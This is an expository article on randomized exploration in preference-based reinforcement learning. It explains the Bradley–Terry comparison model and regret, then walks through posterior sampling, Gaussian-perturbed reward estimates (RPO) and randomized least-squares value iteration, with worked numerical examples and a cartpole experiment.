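# Randomized Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Estimates and Langevin Sampling

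## Learning from comparisons, and why the exact posterior is out of reach

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the standard form of the problem, the agent receives a numerical reward after every action, but for many tasks nobody can supply that number. A person watching a robot arm or reading two drafts of a summary can usually say which attempt was better, even when they couldn't score each movement or word. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses these comparisons instead. The agent makes two attempts, a judge picks one, and from many such choices the agent has to work out what the judge values and how to act on it. When the judge is a person, the method is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use versions of it to train robots and language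 models.

The agent also has to decide which attempts to show. If it only shows what it currently believes is best, it may never discover something better. One solution is to draw a hypothesis about what the judge wants at random, with probability equal to its plausibility given the evidence, and act for one round as if it were true. As *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) recounts, Thompson introduced this idea in 1933 for allocating treatments in medical trials, where doctors want both to help today's patients and to learn which treatment works. When comparisons are the only evidence, the probability distribution over hypotheses is easy to write down but impractical to sample from exactly, except in very small problems.

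### Two policies, two trajectories, one label

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions of length H.

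*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) describes the common form of the protocol. In each round, the agent picks two policies and runs each once from the same starting state, producing trajectories τ⁰ and τ¹. The judge labels the pair 1 if it prefers τ¹ and 0 if it prefers τ⁰. The agent adds the pair and its label to its history and revises its beliefs before the next round. It sees every state and action, so it can learn the dynamics directly, but it can learn about reward only from the labels.

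Behind the labels the theory places a hidden reward function r, worth between 0 and 1 at each step. The reward of a trajectory, r(τ), is the sum over its H steps. The Bradley–Terry model turns two such totals into a probability:

Pr(the judge prefers τ¹ to τ⁰) = σ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If two trajectories are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance, a difference of 3 gives it 95%, and a difference of 5 gives it more than 99%.

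Only the difference enters the formula, so the agent loses a good deal of information about the reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no label probability. The labels also do not directly show which step earned the reward. Wu and Sun give the example of a two-step trajectory with a total reward of 1, where the first step may have earned all of it or each step half. Even if the agent saw the total, that trajectory alone would not distinguish the two cases, and an agent that sees only comparisons does not see the total.

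The steepness of the curve matters as well. At a difference of x the slope of σ is 1 / (2 + e^x + e^(−x)), which is 1/4 at x = 0 and shrinks quickly on both sides. The quantity κ (kappa) is the largest value of one over the slope, taken over all differences that can occur. Totals lie between 0 and H, so differences lie between −H and H, and for the logistic curve

κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H).

That is about 150 at H = 5 and about 22,000 at H = 10. For example, if one candidate reward function puts the gap between a pair of trajectories at 9 and another puts it at 10, the judge picks the worse trajectory about once in 8,100 comparisons under the first and about once in 22,000 under the second. An agent would need thousands of labels on that pair to tell the two functions apart.

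κ describes the least informative pair that could arise, and most pairs are more informative than that. It also depends on the scale of reward. If trajectory totals lie between 0 and 1 instead of between 0 and H, κ falls to about 5. But this is a different assumption about the judge, who now picks the better of two trajectories at most 73% of the time.

The standard measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. Write V(π) for the expected trajectory reward of policy π and V* for that of the best policy. Over T rounds,

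Regret(T) = Σₜ [ 2V* − V(πₜ⁰) − V(πₜ¹) ].

Regret includes the losses of both policies because the agent runs both, so using one purely to explore still adds its losses to the sum. Some papers halve this sum, which changes it only by a constant factor. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T, and the agent learns to act well in the long run. A worst-case regret bound holds for every problem in some class. Bayesian regret averages the same sum over problems drawn from a prior distribution, so an agent with small Bayesian regret can still do poorly on problems that the prior gives little weight.

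### Why the agent has to explore

In RiverSwim, a small test problem with six states and two actions, an agent that doesn't explore can settle for a small reward and miss a much larger one. One action leads quickly to the small reward. The other, if the agent keeps choosing it, gives the best chance of reaching the larger reward at the far end. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses RiverSwim as a test because the small reward is easy to find and tempting to settle for. Learning from comparisons makes the problem worse, because an agent that has settled near the small reward will show the judge two trajectories that both stay there, and the judge's answer will give no information about the far end.

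Showing the judge two runs of the same policy has a further problem. As the policy becomes closer to deterministic, the two trajectories become more alike, the difference in their rewards approaches zero, and the label approaches a coin flip. Wu and Sun therefore recommend pairing a run of the newest policy with a run of an older one, called the comparator policy.

A learner can avoid exploring by using a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. This works if the set is varied enough to cover good behaviour, but, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, whoever collects the data then has to solve the exploration problem.

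### The trouble with optimism

An agent that explores deliberately needs a record of what it has tested. Suppose that reward is linear in d known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), with the vector θ unknown. In a tabular problem, one small enough to list every state and action, there can be one feature for each state–action pair, and the features of a trajectory are then simply its visit counts. A comparison gives information about θ along one direction, x = φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰), the difference between the two trajectories' summed features. The design matrix adds up these directions:

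Σ = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where λ is a small positive constant. The norm ‖x‖ = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) then measures how uncertain the agent still is about direction x. If it has compared along x alone, n times, the squared norm is |x|² / (λ + n|x|²), which falls roughly as 1/n. In directions it has never compared, the norm stays at its starting value.

Under optimism, the best-known principle for exploration, the agent chooses the policy with the highest plausible value. With comparisons, this means maximizing the estimated value of π plus a bonus proportional to ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖, where φ(π) is the expected feature vector of policy π and π′ is the comparator. A related method drops the estimated value and looks for the most informative pair of policies. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) propose collecting trajectories by searching all pairs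 of policies at every iteration for the pair that maximizes the norm of the feature difference. Such methods have good statistical guarantees, but the maximization is difficult to carry out.

Ordinary planning is easy because rewards add up over steps. Dynamic programming starts at the last step and works backwards, finding the best action in each state regardless of how the agent got there. A bonus defined by a norm does not add up over steps. Suppose each action in a two-step problem moves a single feature up or down by 1, and the bonus is the absolute value of the sum. Two moves in the same direction score 2, and two in opposite directions score 0. The right second action depends on the first, so a planner working backwards cannot choose it.

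Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, identified the obstacle in a related problem, where the agent sees one total score per trajectory instead of a comparison. Expected reward is linear in a policy's expected visit counts, and the bonus is a convex function of them. Maximizing a convex function over a set like the possible visit counts is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. This difficulty arises even in tabular problems whose dynamics the agent already knows. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons. Enumerating the policies is also impractical, because S states, A actions and H steps give A^(SH) deterministic policies, which is already 2^100 for ten states, two actions and ten steps. The argument places the problem in a class that is hard in general, but does not show that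 each small instance is hard. Still, nobody has offered an efficient method for the general tabular case, and Wu and Sun add that several of the optimistic algorithms must maintain a set of surviving policies that can be exponentially large.

Up to scaling, the bonus, which is the norm of φ(π) − φ(π′), is the largest advantage that any reward vector in a certain ellipsoid gives π over π′. An optimistic agent therefore maximizes over both a policy and the reward vector that favors it most. Once the reward vector is fixed, finding the best policy is ordinary planning. The difficult part is the search over reward vectors, which an agent can avoid by picking one at random.

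### Posterior sampling

In posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, the agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models of the problem. After each round it applies Bayes' rule to get the posterior, the distribution given everything seen so far. It then draws one model at random from the posterior, computes the best policy for that model, and runs it. Where the evidence is thin, the sampled models and their policies vary widely, so the agent explores. As evidence accumulates, the draws vary less and exploration fades on its own.

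Each round requires drawing one sample and solving one ordinary planning problem. Existing planners can do the planning, and dynamic programming does it exactly in the tabular case.

The reason it works, when the draw is exact, is short enough to give in full. Conditional on the history, the true model M* and the sampled model Mₜ have the same distribution. So the best achievable value in M* and the best achievable value in Mₜ have the same expectation. The expected loss in a round is the best value in M* minus the value of πₜ in M*. Replace the former by the best value in Mₜ, which is by construction the value of πₜ in Mₜ, and the expected loss becomes

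E[ value of πₜ in Mₜ − value of πₜ in M* ].

The unknown optimal policy no longer appears, leaving only the error in predicting the value of a policy that the agent is about to run. Running that policy yields data on this error, so the agent cannot keep making large errors of this kind without learning from them.

For ordinary numerical rewards, how well exact posterior sampling performs is now settled, at least in the tabular case. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that its Bayesian regret over T episodes is of order √(SAH³T), up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. No algorithm can improve on that leading term on the hardest priors. Earlier proofs either gave a bound larger by a factor that grows with the number of states or the horizon, or required the prior to treat different parts of the problem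 as independent. Goo and Hong allow any prior, including one under which learning about one state changes beliefs about all the others. They assume exact posterior draws and exact planning, and note that exact inference may still be difficult for a general prior. The agent in their theorem also sees rewards at each step, so the result is a benchmark for posterior sampling but does not directly cover learning from comparisons.

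For feedback on whole trajectories and known dynamics, Efroni and colleagues prove regret bounds of order SAH√T for an intractable optimistic method and (SA)^(3/2)·H√T for a tractable sampling method that adds Gaussian noise to the fitted reward. The second bound is larger by a factor of √(SA), or about 4.5 with ten states and two actions. That seems a modest increase for an algorithm that one can run, though both are upper bounds and may not be tight.

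### Posterior sampling from comparisons

Wu and Sun's algorithm PbTS (preference-based Thompson sampling) applies the principle to comparisons. The agent keeps one posterior over the dynamics and one over the reward function. The density of a reward function r in the latter is proportional to its prior density times one factor for each past comparison, namely the probability that r assigns to the label the judge gave. In round t the agent

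1. draws dynamics Pₜ and a reward function rₜ from the two posteriors;
2. computes the best policy for that pair, and takes the policy of the previous round as comparator;
3. runs both, and estimates how far two random draws from the reward posterior would disagree about the gap between the two trajectories;
4. asks the judge for a label only if the expected disagreement exceeds a threshold ε.

The choice of comparator matters for the proof. Labels never determine the absolute level of reward, so the value of πₜ under rₜ might be far from its true value however many labels the agent has collected. Wu and Sun therefore subtract the comparator's value under each reward and work with the gap between the two policies, which labels do help estimate. The subtraction doesn't change the expected error in the value of πₜ, because the comparator was fixed before the agent drew rₜ. Given the history,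 rₜ and the true reward have the same distribution, so they assign the comparator the same value in expectation. Counting regret for both policies only about doubles the total, since each comparator is the previous round's policy.

The resulting bound on Bayesian regret is

Õ( Tε + H²·dim(P)·√(T·ι_P) + κ·dim(R)·√(T·ι_R) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The middle term is the cost of learning the dynamics and the last term the cost of learning the reward. Here dim is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the values at earlier inputs never pin down the value at the next. For the reward, the inputs are pairs of trajectories and the values are reward gaps. Each ι is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover the class finely. For a reward linear in d features both quantities are of order d, up to logarithms, so the last term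 comes to about κ·d^(3/2)·√T.

With ε = 1/√T, regret grows as √T, and the bound on the number of labels allows one in every round. With a larger threshold, ε = T^(−1/4), regret grows as T^(3/4), but the number of labels grows only as √T. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound under which this tradeoff between regret and labels has the best possible dependence on T.

κ limits how useful the bound is in practice. Regret can never exceed 2HT, since each of the two policies loses at most H per round. Ignoring hidden constants, the reward term falls below this ceiling only once T exceeds (κ/(2H))² times a factor for the complexity of the reward class, which is about d³ in the linear case. The quantity (κ/(2H))² is about 230 at H = 5 and about 1.2 million at H = 10. An agent may well learn much faster than this, since κ describes the worst possible pair, but the √T rate alone is no reason to expect fast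 learning over long episodes.

PbTS had an asymptotic forerunner in Dueling Posterior Sampling, in which Novoseller and colleagues draw two independent models per round and let their best policies compete. They proved that its Bayesian regret approaches a rate of S√(2An·log A) after n individual time steps, with high probability and under a linear preference curve, without saying how long the approach takes. More recently Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, obtained √T regret for a variant that samples a function giving the long-run value of each action, on the assumption that an enlarged class of such functions is closed under the one-step planning update. (They state κ = 2 for the logistic curve, which must be a slip: its slope never exceeds 1/4, so κ cannot be below 4.)

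Wu and Sun, and Feng and Fu, both identify computing the posterior as the bottleneck. Their theorems assume that the agent can sample from it exactly.

### Why there is no formula for the posterior

A problem with a single unknown is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that an agent moves over a board on which some squares are red, and that each step on a red square is worth θ to the judge, who may like red squares or dislike them. Nothing else matters. The prior on θ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If one trajectory visits x more red squares than the other and the judge prefers it, Bayes' rule gives

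posterior density of θ ∝ e^(−θ²/2) · 1 / (1 + e^(−xθ)).

If the judge had instead reported a numerical score with Gaussian noise, the second factor would also have been the exponential of a quadratic in θ. The sum of two quadratics is a quadratic, so the posterior would have been another Gaussian, and a mean and a variance would have been enough to describe it after any amount of data. Novoseller and colleagues get a Gaussian to sample from in much this way, by treating the preference curve as a straight line and fitting the reward by Bayesian linear regression. The logarithm of the logistic factor is −log(1 + e^(−xθ)), which is nearly flat on one side and nearly a straight line on the other, so adding it to a quadratic does not give a quadratic. Each further comparison adds another such term, and in general the terms cannot be combined. After n different comparisons the posterior is a product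 of n + 1 factors, with no standard form and no simple formula for the constant that makes it integrate to 1.

The departure from a Gaussian hardly matters when x = 1, where the exact posterior has mean 0.41 and variance 0.83 and is almost symmetric. When x = 10, the posterior looks like the right half of a bell curve with a slightly blurred edge at zero, because the judge has almost settled that red is good but revealed little about how good. The exact posterior then gives θ < 0 a probability of about 5.5%, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives it about 10%. The sign of θ decides which policy is best in this problem, so an agent sampling from the Gaussian would deliberately avoid red squares almost twice as often as one sampling from the true posterior.

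With one unknown, the agent could evaluate the density on a grid of, say, a thousand points and draw from that. With d unknowns, the same grid has 1000^d points, which is infeasible well before d reaches 20, and tabular problems have one unknown for every state–action pair. For any given θ, the agent can still quickly evaluate the product of factors and its gradient, up to the missing constant. In the linear case, the log density is also concave, so it has a single peak, which standard optimization finds quickly.

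A substitute for the exact draw has to be built from these pieces, and it should give a reward for each state and action so that the agent can still use ordinary planning, which made sampling attractive. Once the draws no longer come from the true posterior, the sampled and true models no longer share a distribution, so the unknown optimal policy no longer cancels out of the regret. Proofs can instead rely on a weaker property called optimism: with at least some fixed probability in each round, the best policy's value under the sampled model is at least the optimal policy's value under the true model. This requires draws wide enough, in the directions that no comparison has tested, to cover the agent's errors. The draws must also narrow as labels come in, or the agent will keep running experiments it no longer needs. Drawing from a Gaussian around the fitted reward sets the width by a formula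 that uses the design matrix. Langevin sampling follows the gradient of the log-posterior and adds noise at every step. It takes the width from the posterior itself and doesn't need the posterior's normalizing constant, but the quality of its draws depends on how many steps the agent can run.

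## Sampling a reward from a Gaussian around the fitted one

The simplest substitute for a posterior draw is the best-fitting reward plus Gaussian noise. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use this idea in Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO) and prove that, with high probability, its regret grows as √T for every reward function in their class. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than the Bayesian one for PbTS. The core of the proof comes from *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2016), which studies linear bandits. In a linear bandit, there are no states and no planning, and the agent repeatedly picks a vector x from a given set and sees a noisy reward with mean θ·x.

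### One round of the algorithm

RPO assumes a reward linear in d known features, with a true vector θ* no longer than a known limit B. In each round the agent

1. fits the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the vector θ̂ of length at most B that makes the labels so far most probable;
2. draws a vector θ̃ from a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance β²Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the design matrix;
3. gives θ̃ to a standard reinforcement-learning solver, which returns a nearly optimal policy π for that reward;
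4. runs π and the previous round's policy π′ once each, asks the judge to compare the two trajectories, and adds the result to the data and to Σ.

Step 1 is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Step 2 needs d independent normal random numbers and some matrix arithmetic.

The factor Σ⁻¹ narrows the noise in each direction as comparisons test it, and the constant β sets the overall width. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues choose it so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true vector satisfies

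(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ* − θ̂) ≤ β²

in every round. This describes an ellipsoid around the fit, and it requires β² of order κ·(d·log t + log(1/δ)), plus a small term for the regularizer. The factor κ comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. A comparison along x adds curvature equal to xxᵀ times the slope of the preference curve, and that slope can be as small as 1/κ.

### Why this Gaussian is not the posterior

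With enough data, the posterior is also close to a Gaussian, but its inverse covariance weights each comparison by the slope of the preference curve at the estimated reward difference. This slope is 1/4 for a near-tie and much smaller for a lopsided pair. RPO's design matrix gives every comparison weight 1, and the factor β² widens the Gaussian enough to cover the worst case. If all comparisons had the same slope s, the posterior covariance would be about Σ⁻¹/s, and RPO's variance would be β²s times as large. Ignoring logarithms, that factor is about d when every pair is as lopsided as possible and κd/4 when every pair is a near-tie.

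In the one-parameter example with the red squares, after the judge prefers a trajectory with ten more red squares, the exact posterior gives a 5.5% chance that red squares are bad (θ < 0). For RPO, take B = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 5%. The likelihood rises with θ, so the fitted value is the largest allowed, θ̂ = 1. The formula for β gives about 390 and the design matrix is the number 101, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 39. The sampled θ is then negative 49% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 would take about 3,300 such comparisons.

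For linear bandits, the widened Gaussian does have a Bayesian interpretation. According to *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026), it is exactly a tempered posterior, in which the agent raises the likelihood to a power α of at most about 1/d, so d observations count roughly as much as one. However, a tempered posterior for comparisons would still weight pairs by slope, so RPO's Gaussian isn't a tempered posterior either.

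The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian for the proof to work. Abeille and Lazaric showed that it can come from any distribution with two properties. Before the agent rescales the noise by β and Σ, its component in any fixed direction must exceed 1 with at least some constant probability, and its length must rarely be much more than √d. A standard Gaussian has both properties, and so does a uniform distribution over a ball of radius √d.

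### Why at least one sample in seven is optimistic

Labels reveal only differences in reward, so the proof measures optimism relative to the comparator π′. Let

Δ(θ) = max over π of θ·(φ(π) − φ(π′))

be the largest advantage that any policy has over π′ when the reward vector is θ. The sample is optimistic if Δ(θ̃) ≥ Δ(θ*).

Let π* be the policy that is truly best, and let u = φ(π*) − φ(π′). Then Δ(θ*) = θ*·u. Under the sampled reward, the best policy does at least as well as π*, so Δ(θ̃) ≥ θ̃·u. The sample is therefore optimistic whenever θ̃·u ≥ θ*·u. Now split the difference around the fit:

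θ̃·u − θ*·u = (θ̃ − θ̂)·u − (θ* − θ̂)·u.

The last term is the estimation error in direction u. If θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this error by β‖u‖, where ‖u‖ = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) is the uncertainty in that direction. The first term on the right is the noise in the same direction. It is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance uᵀ(β²Σ⁻¹)u = β²‖u‖², so it equals β‖u‖Z for a standard normal Z. Putting the two together,

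θ̃·u − θ*·u ≥ β‖u‖·(Z − 1).

The right-hand side is at least zero whenever Z ≥ 1, which has probability 0.159. This probability does not depend on d, κ or the amount of data.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a looser estimate of the normal tail, 1/(4√(eπ)) ≈ 0.086, but prove the slightly stronger result that, with at least this probability, Δ(θ̃) is at least as large as the maximum of Δ over the ellipsoid. This maximum is what the intractable optimistic method would search for. The argument above also gives this result, with probability 0.159, if u belongs to the optimistic method's policy instead of π*.

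The calculation treats u as fixed while Z varies, so the agent must choose the comparator without looking at this round's noise. If it instead used the best policy for θ̃ as the comparator, Δ(θ̃) would be zero whatever the noise, and the sample could never be optimistic unless the comparator was already optimal. The previous round's policy meets this requirement because the agent chose it before drawing the new noise.

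### From occasional optimism to a regret bound

The loss of policy π in one round is V* − V(π). Let v = φ(π) − φ(π′) be the feature difference that the agent is about to test. Subtracting the comparator's value from both terms turns the loss into Δ(θ*) − θ*·v. With an exact solver Δ(θ̃) = θ̃·v, so

loss = [Δ(θ*) − Δ(θ̃)] + (θ̃ − θ*)·v.

The second term is an error in predicting the comparison the agent is about to make. The bracket is zero or negative if the sample is optimistic, but in most rounds the sample may not be optimistic.

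To bound the bracket in the other rounds, imagine a second draw θ̃₂ from the same Gaussian that happens to be optimistic, and let v₂ be the feature difference for its best policy. Optimism means that Δ(θ*) ≤ θ̃₂·v₂. The policy behind v₂ was also available under θ̃, so Δ(θ̃) ≥ θ̃·v₂. Subtracting gives

Δ(θ*) − Δ(θ̃) ≤ (θ̃₂ − θ̃)·v₂ ≤ 2ρ‖v₂‖,

where ρ is a radius around the fit, in the same units as β, that almost every draw stays within. This holds for every optimistic second draw inside that radius, so it also holds on average over them. If such draws make up a share p of all draws, the average of ‖v₂‖ over them is at most 1/p times its average over all draws. The second draw has the same distribution as the real one, so the average over all draws is the expected value of ‖v‖. (Requiring the second draw to be inside the radius as well as optimistic lowers p a little; Abeille and Lazaric show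 that at least half of it remains.)

The loss from a pessimistic sample is therefore at most 2ρ/p times the expected uncertainty of the comparison the agent makes in that round. The loss can be large only when this uncertainty is large, in which case the agent learns something from the label.

Uncertainty along a direction shrinks as the agent makes more comparisons along it. The n-th comparison has a squared norm of about 1/n, so the sum of the first n squared norms grows only like log n. With d directions, the squared norms over T rounds add up to at most about 2d·log T, and by Cauchy–Schwarz the norms themselves add up to at most about √(2dT·log T). The agent observes single trajectories, while v is an average over trajectories, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues account for this difference with an extra factor of 2.

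Three factors make up the final bound: β contributes √(κd), the length of the noise vector contributes another √d because ρ is about β√d, and the sum of norms contributes √(dT). With the logarithms restored,

Regret(T) = O( √(κ·d³·T·log³(dT/δ)) ).

κ appears under the square root here, whereas the bound for PbTS is proportional to κ itself. Without constants and logarithms, RPO's bound falls below the trivial ceiling of 2HT once T exceeds κd³/(4H²), which is 1.5d³ at H = 5 and 55d³ at H = 10. Both thresholds are far below those for PbTS. But the explicit constants in RPO's proof multiply its thresholds by tens of thousands, so the bound is better for comparing algorithms than for predicting how many labels one of them will need.

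### How accurate the solver must be

No practical solver is exact, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume one that, for any reward vector, returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best with high probability. The error ε enters the argument above twice, once in the decomposition of the loss and once in the bound on pessimistic rounds, so it adds at most 2εT over T rounds. RPO sets ε = 1/√T, which makes the added term 2√T, no larger in order than the rest of the bound. If ε were fixed, the term would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed the rest of the bound.

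This assumption lets the theorem cover any decision process, including ones with unknown dynamics, but the regret sum excludes any episodes the solver uses to learn. A solver that learns by trial and error typically needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², which here means about T episodes in every round. Reward-free algorithms, which explore the dynamics once and can then plan for any reward, would in theory reduce the total number of episodes. Practitioners rarely use them and usually choose a policy-gradient method such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which lacks the assumed guarantee.

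### What the extra √d buys

An optimistic agent that could solve its planning problem would stay within β of the fit rather than within ρ, and its regret would grow with d instead of d^(3/2). The noise vector has length about √d, but its component along any direction fixed in advance is only about 1. The agent chooses its policy after drawing the noise and looks for the one that scores highest under the sampled reward, so the direction v can line up with much of the noise.

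Dividing the noise by √d would remove the extra factor, but optimism would then require Z ≥ √d. For d = 20, the probability of this is about four in a million, and that probability is in the denominator of the regret bound.

An agent without the extra width can actually fail, so the danger is not only a weakness of the proof. In *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, Hamidi and Bayati (2020) constructed linear bandits in which such an agent keeps losing reward at a constant rate for a number of rounds exponential in d. The agent chooses between an action worth exactly zero and an action A that points along its estimation error. A's true value is positive, but the agent estimates it as negative. Only about 1/√d of the noise's length falls along A, so the sampled value of A almost always stays negative and the agent picks the zero action. It learns nothing from that choice, so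 it starts the next round with the same beliefs. In the rigorous versions, the agent's assumptions about the prior or the observation noise are slightly wrong, but the error can be seemingly harmless, such as assuming the observations are noisier than they are. A preference-based agent can also take an uninformative action, by showing the judge two trajectories with identical features.

Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, proved that the extra width is unnecessary when the action set is smoothly curved, like a ball. Their regret bound for unmodified Thompson sampling grows as d√T up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate for the ball.

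A rough calculation for a unit ball and a true vector of length 1 shows why. The best action for θ̃ is the unit vector in its direction. If the noise has variance s² in some sideways direction, it tilts the action by about s. This reduces the reward by only about s²/2 and adds about s² to the design matrix in that direction. Since s² is one over the information gathered so far, the information after n rounds grows like √n, and the loss per round shrinks like d/√n. The total loss over T rounds is therefore of order d√T. The samples need not be optimistic for this to work, because a tilt in any direction is informative.

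Preference-based problems usually lack this geometry. In a tabular problem, the possible expected visit counts form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and the best policy is at a corner. A small change in θ̃ usually leaves the same corner optimal, so the agent learns nothing about the other directions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that the new assumptions do not directly apply to their setting. Even for linear bandits, Abeille and colleagues leave open which action sets allow the better rate.

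*Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári, 2026) keeps the width of the noise but adds the absolute value of the noise in direction x to the estimated reward of x. With suitable scaling, this bonus has the same average for each fixed x as the optimistic bonus, so the proof no longer has to handle pessimistic rounds separately. The agent can find the best action by solving two ordinary maximization problems, one with the noise vector and one with its negative, and keeping the better answer. The regret bound still grows as d^(3/2) because, as before, the chosen action depends on the noise. Taking the largest of many such perturbations brings the bonus closer to the optimistic one, but Kitamura and colleagues have no regret guarantee for any finite number of them.

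### Exploring first and choosing a policy at the end

When only the final policy matters, for example when all the learning happens in a simulator, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues center the Gaussian at zero instead of at θ̂. The sampled reward is then pure noise, largest in the directions where θ̂ is least certain, and the solver finds policies that explore those directions. After T rounds the agent averages all its fitted vectors θ̂ and returns a nearly optimal policy for the average.

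With high probability, the value of that policy is within O(√(κd³/T)) of the best, up to logarithmic factors, so reaching a gap of ε takes about κd³/ε² rounds. The proof uses the same optimism argument. The final policy's error is at most a multiple of the largest bonus ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ over all policies π. Nobody can compute that maximum efficiently, but a random draw matches or exceeds it with probability at least 0.159.

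The label complexity of Zhan and colleagues' method includes a term of order κ²d²/ε². RPO is better by a factor of κ and worse by a factor of d, which heavily favors RPO when episodes are long. However, RPO's regret can grow in proportion to T during learning, because the agent doesn't try to act well until the end. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could achieve both guarantees.

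### Asking for labels in batches

RPO must wait for a label in every round, which is impractical if the judge is a person, and many of its comparisons are nearly redundant. The lazy version collects trajectory pairs over several rounds without requesting labels. During these rounds, it draws fresh noise each time but keeps the same fit and design matrix, and its comparator is a nearly optimal policy for the fitted reward.

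The agent uses det Σ to decide when to stop collecting pairs. The volume of the ellipsoid around θ̂ is proportional to 1/√det Σ, so the determinant measures how much the comparisons have narrowed down the reward. The agent computes what the determinant would be if every pair in the current batch were labeled. Once this exceeds 1 + C times the old value, the agent sends comparisons to the judge, who can label them in parallel, and refits the reward.

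The agent need not send every pair for labeling. D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments, chooses the comparisons that maximize det Σ. Adding a comparison along x multiplies det Σ by 1 + ‖x‖², so a greedy procedure picks the pair with the largest norm, updates Σ and repeats. It may pick the same pair more than once, and it stops when det Σ reaches the value it would have if every pair were labeled once, or when it has used as many labels as there are pairs. The norm is hard to maximize over all policies, but with a finite list of recorded trajectories the agent can check each pair. The greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible gain in log det Σ for the same number of labels.

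The regret bound grows only by a constant factor that includes √(1 + C), and the number of batches is of order d·log T. For example, with d = 10, C = 1, λ close to 1 and trajectory features of length at most 1, the formula gives about 100 batches over 10,000 rounds. The theory guarantees fewer interruptions but not fewer labels, because in the worst case any algorithm with √T regret needs a number of labels proportional to T.

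### The cartpole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested RPO in Nvidia's Isaac Lab on a simulated cart that moves left and right to balance a pole. A program generated the preferences from the task's built-in reward, and PPO was the solver. Each run had 30 rounds, with 30 PPO updates and five comparisons of 150-step trajectories per round, so it used at most 150 labels. Over 10 runs, RPO and two lazy versions, with and without D-optimal selection, all performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The version with D-optimal selection reached the highest performance and used the fewest labels. The pure-exploration variants performed poorly during training but also ended with good policies, as the theory predicts.

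The experiment shows that the method runs and that a small number of labels can be enough on an easy task. It doesn't show that the noise helped, because it didn't compare the method with an agent that simply follows the fitted reward. It also didn't use the β from the theorem. Instead, β was 0.01 plus the larger of 1 and log t, which stays below 3.5 over 30 rounds. If each of the 150 steps could earn up to one unit of reward, κ would be about 10⁶⁵, and the theorem would require noise too wide for any practical number of labels to overcome.

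Collecting the labels was also a smaller burden than running the simulation. PPO with the true reward trained for 50 updates, or about 4.9 million simulated steps. RPO trained for 30 rounds of 30 updates, which is 900 updates, or about 88 million steps at the same batch size. A simulator can supply these steps in minutes, but a physical robot could not, and the regret bound does not include them. Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI learns the dynamics from the same episodes it shows the judge, so its bound does include the data needed to learn them.

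## Adding noise inside value iteration when the dynamics are unknown

Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI (preference-based and randomized least-squares value iteration) has no separate solver to learn the dynamics, so it has to explore them as well as the reward. It adds Gaussian noise to the fitted reward, as RPO does, and also adds noise at every step of the planning calculation. The planning noise comes from randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), an algorithm for agents that see a numerical reward after each action.

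### Noise in the regression

Value iteration uses dynamic programming to compute Q_h(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s at step h. This value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, assuming the best actions from then on. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate this expectation by regression on the transitions it has seen.

*Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (Agrawal, Chen and Jiang, 2021) describes the tabular version of RLSVI, which is the easiest to follow. Before each episode, the agent adds independent Gaussian noise to every reward it has recorded. Working backwards from the last step, it then fits the value of each state–action pair to the average of the perturbed reward plus the fitted value of the next state. Finally, it runs the policy that picks the highest-valued action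 in each state.

Averaging reduces the noise in a state-action pair's fitted value to a variance of β/(2(n+1)) after n visits, where β sets the overall scale. The values of frequently visited pairs therefore hardly change, while those of rarely visited pairs can be much too high or too low. The regression carries these errors back to earlier steps. In RiverSwim, a high draw at the far end raises the value of every state on the way there, so the agent swims the whole distance in one episode. An agent that explored by choosing some of its actions at random would have to pick the right one many times in a row by chance.

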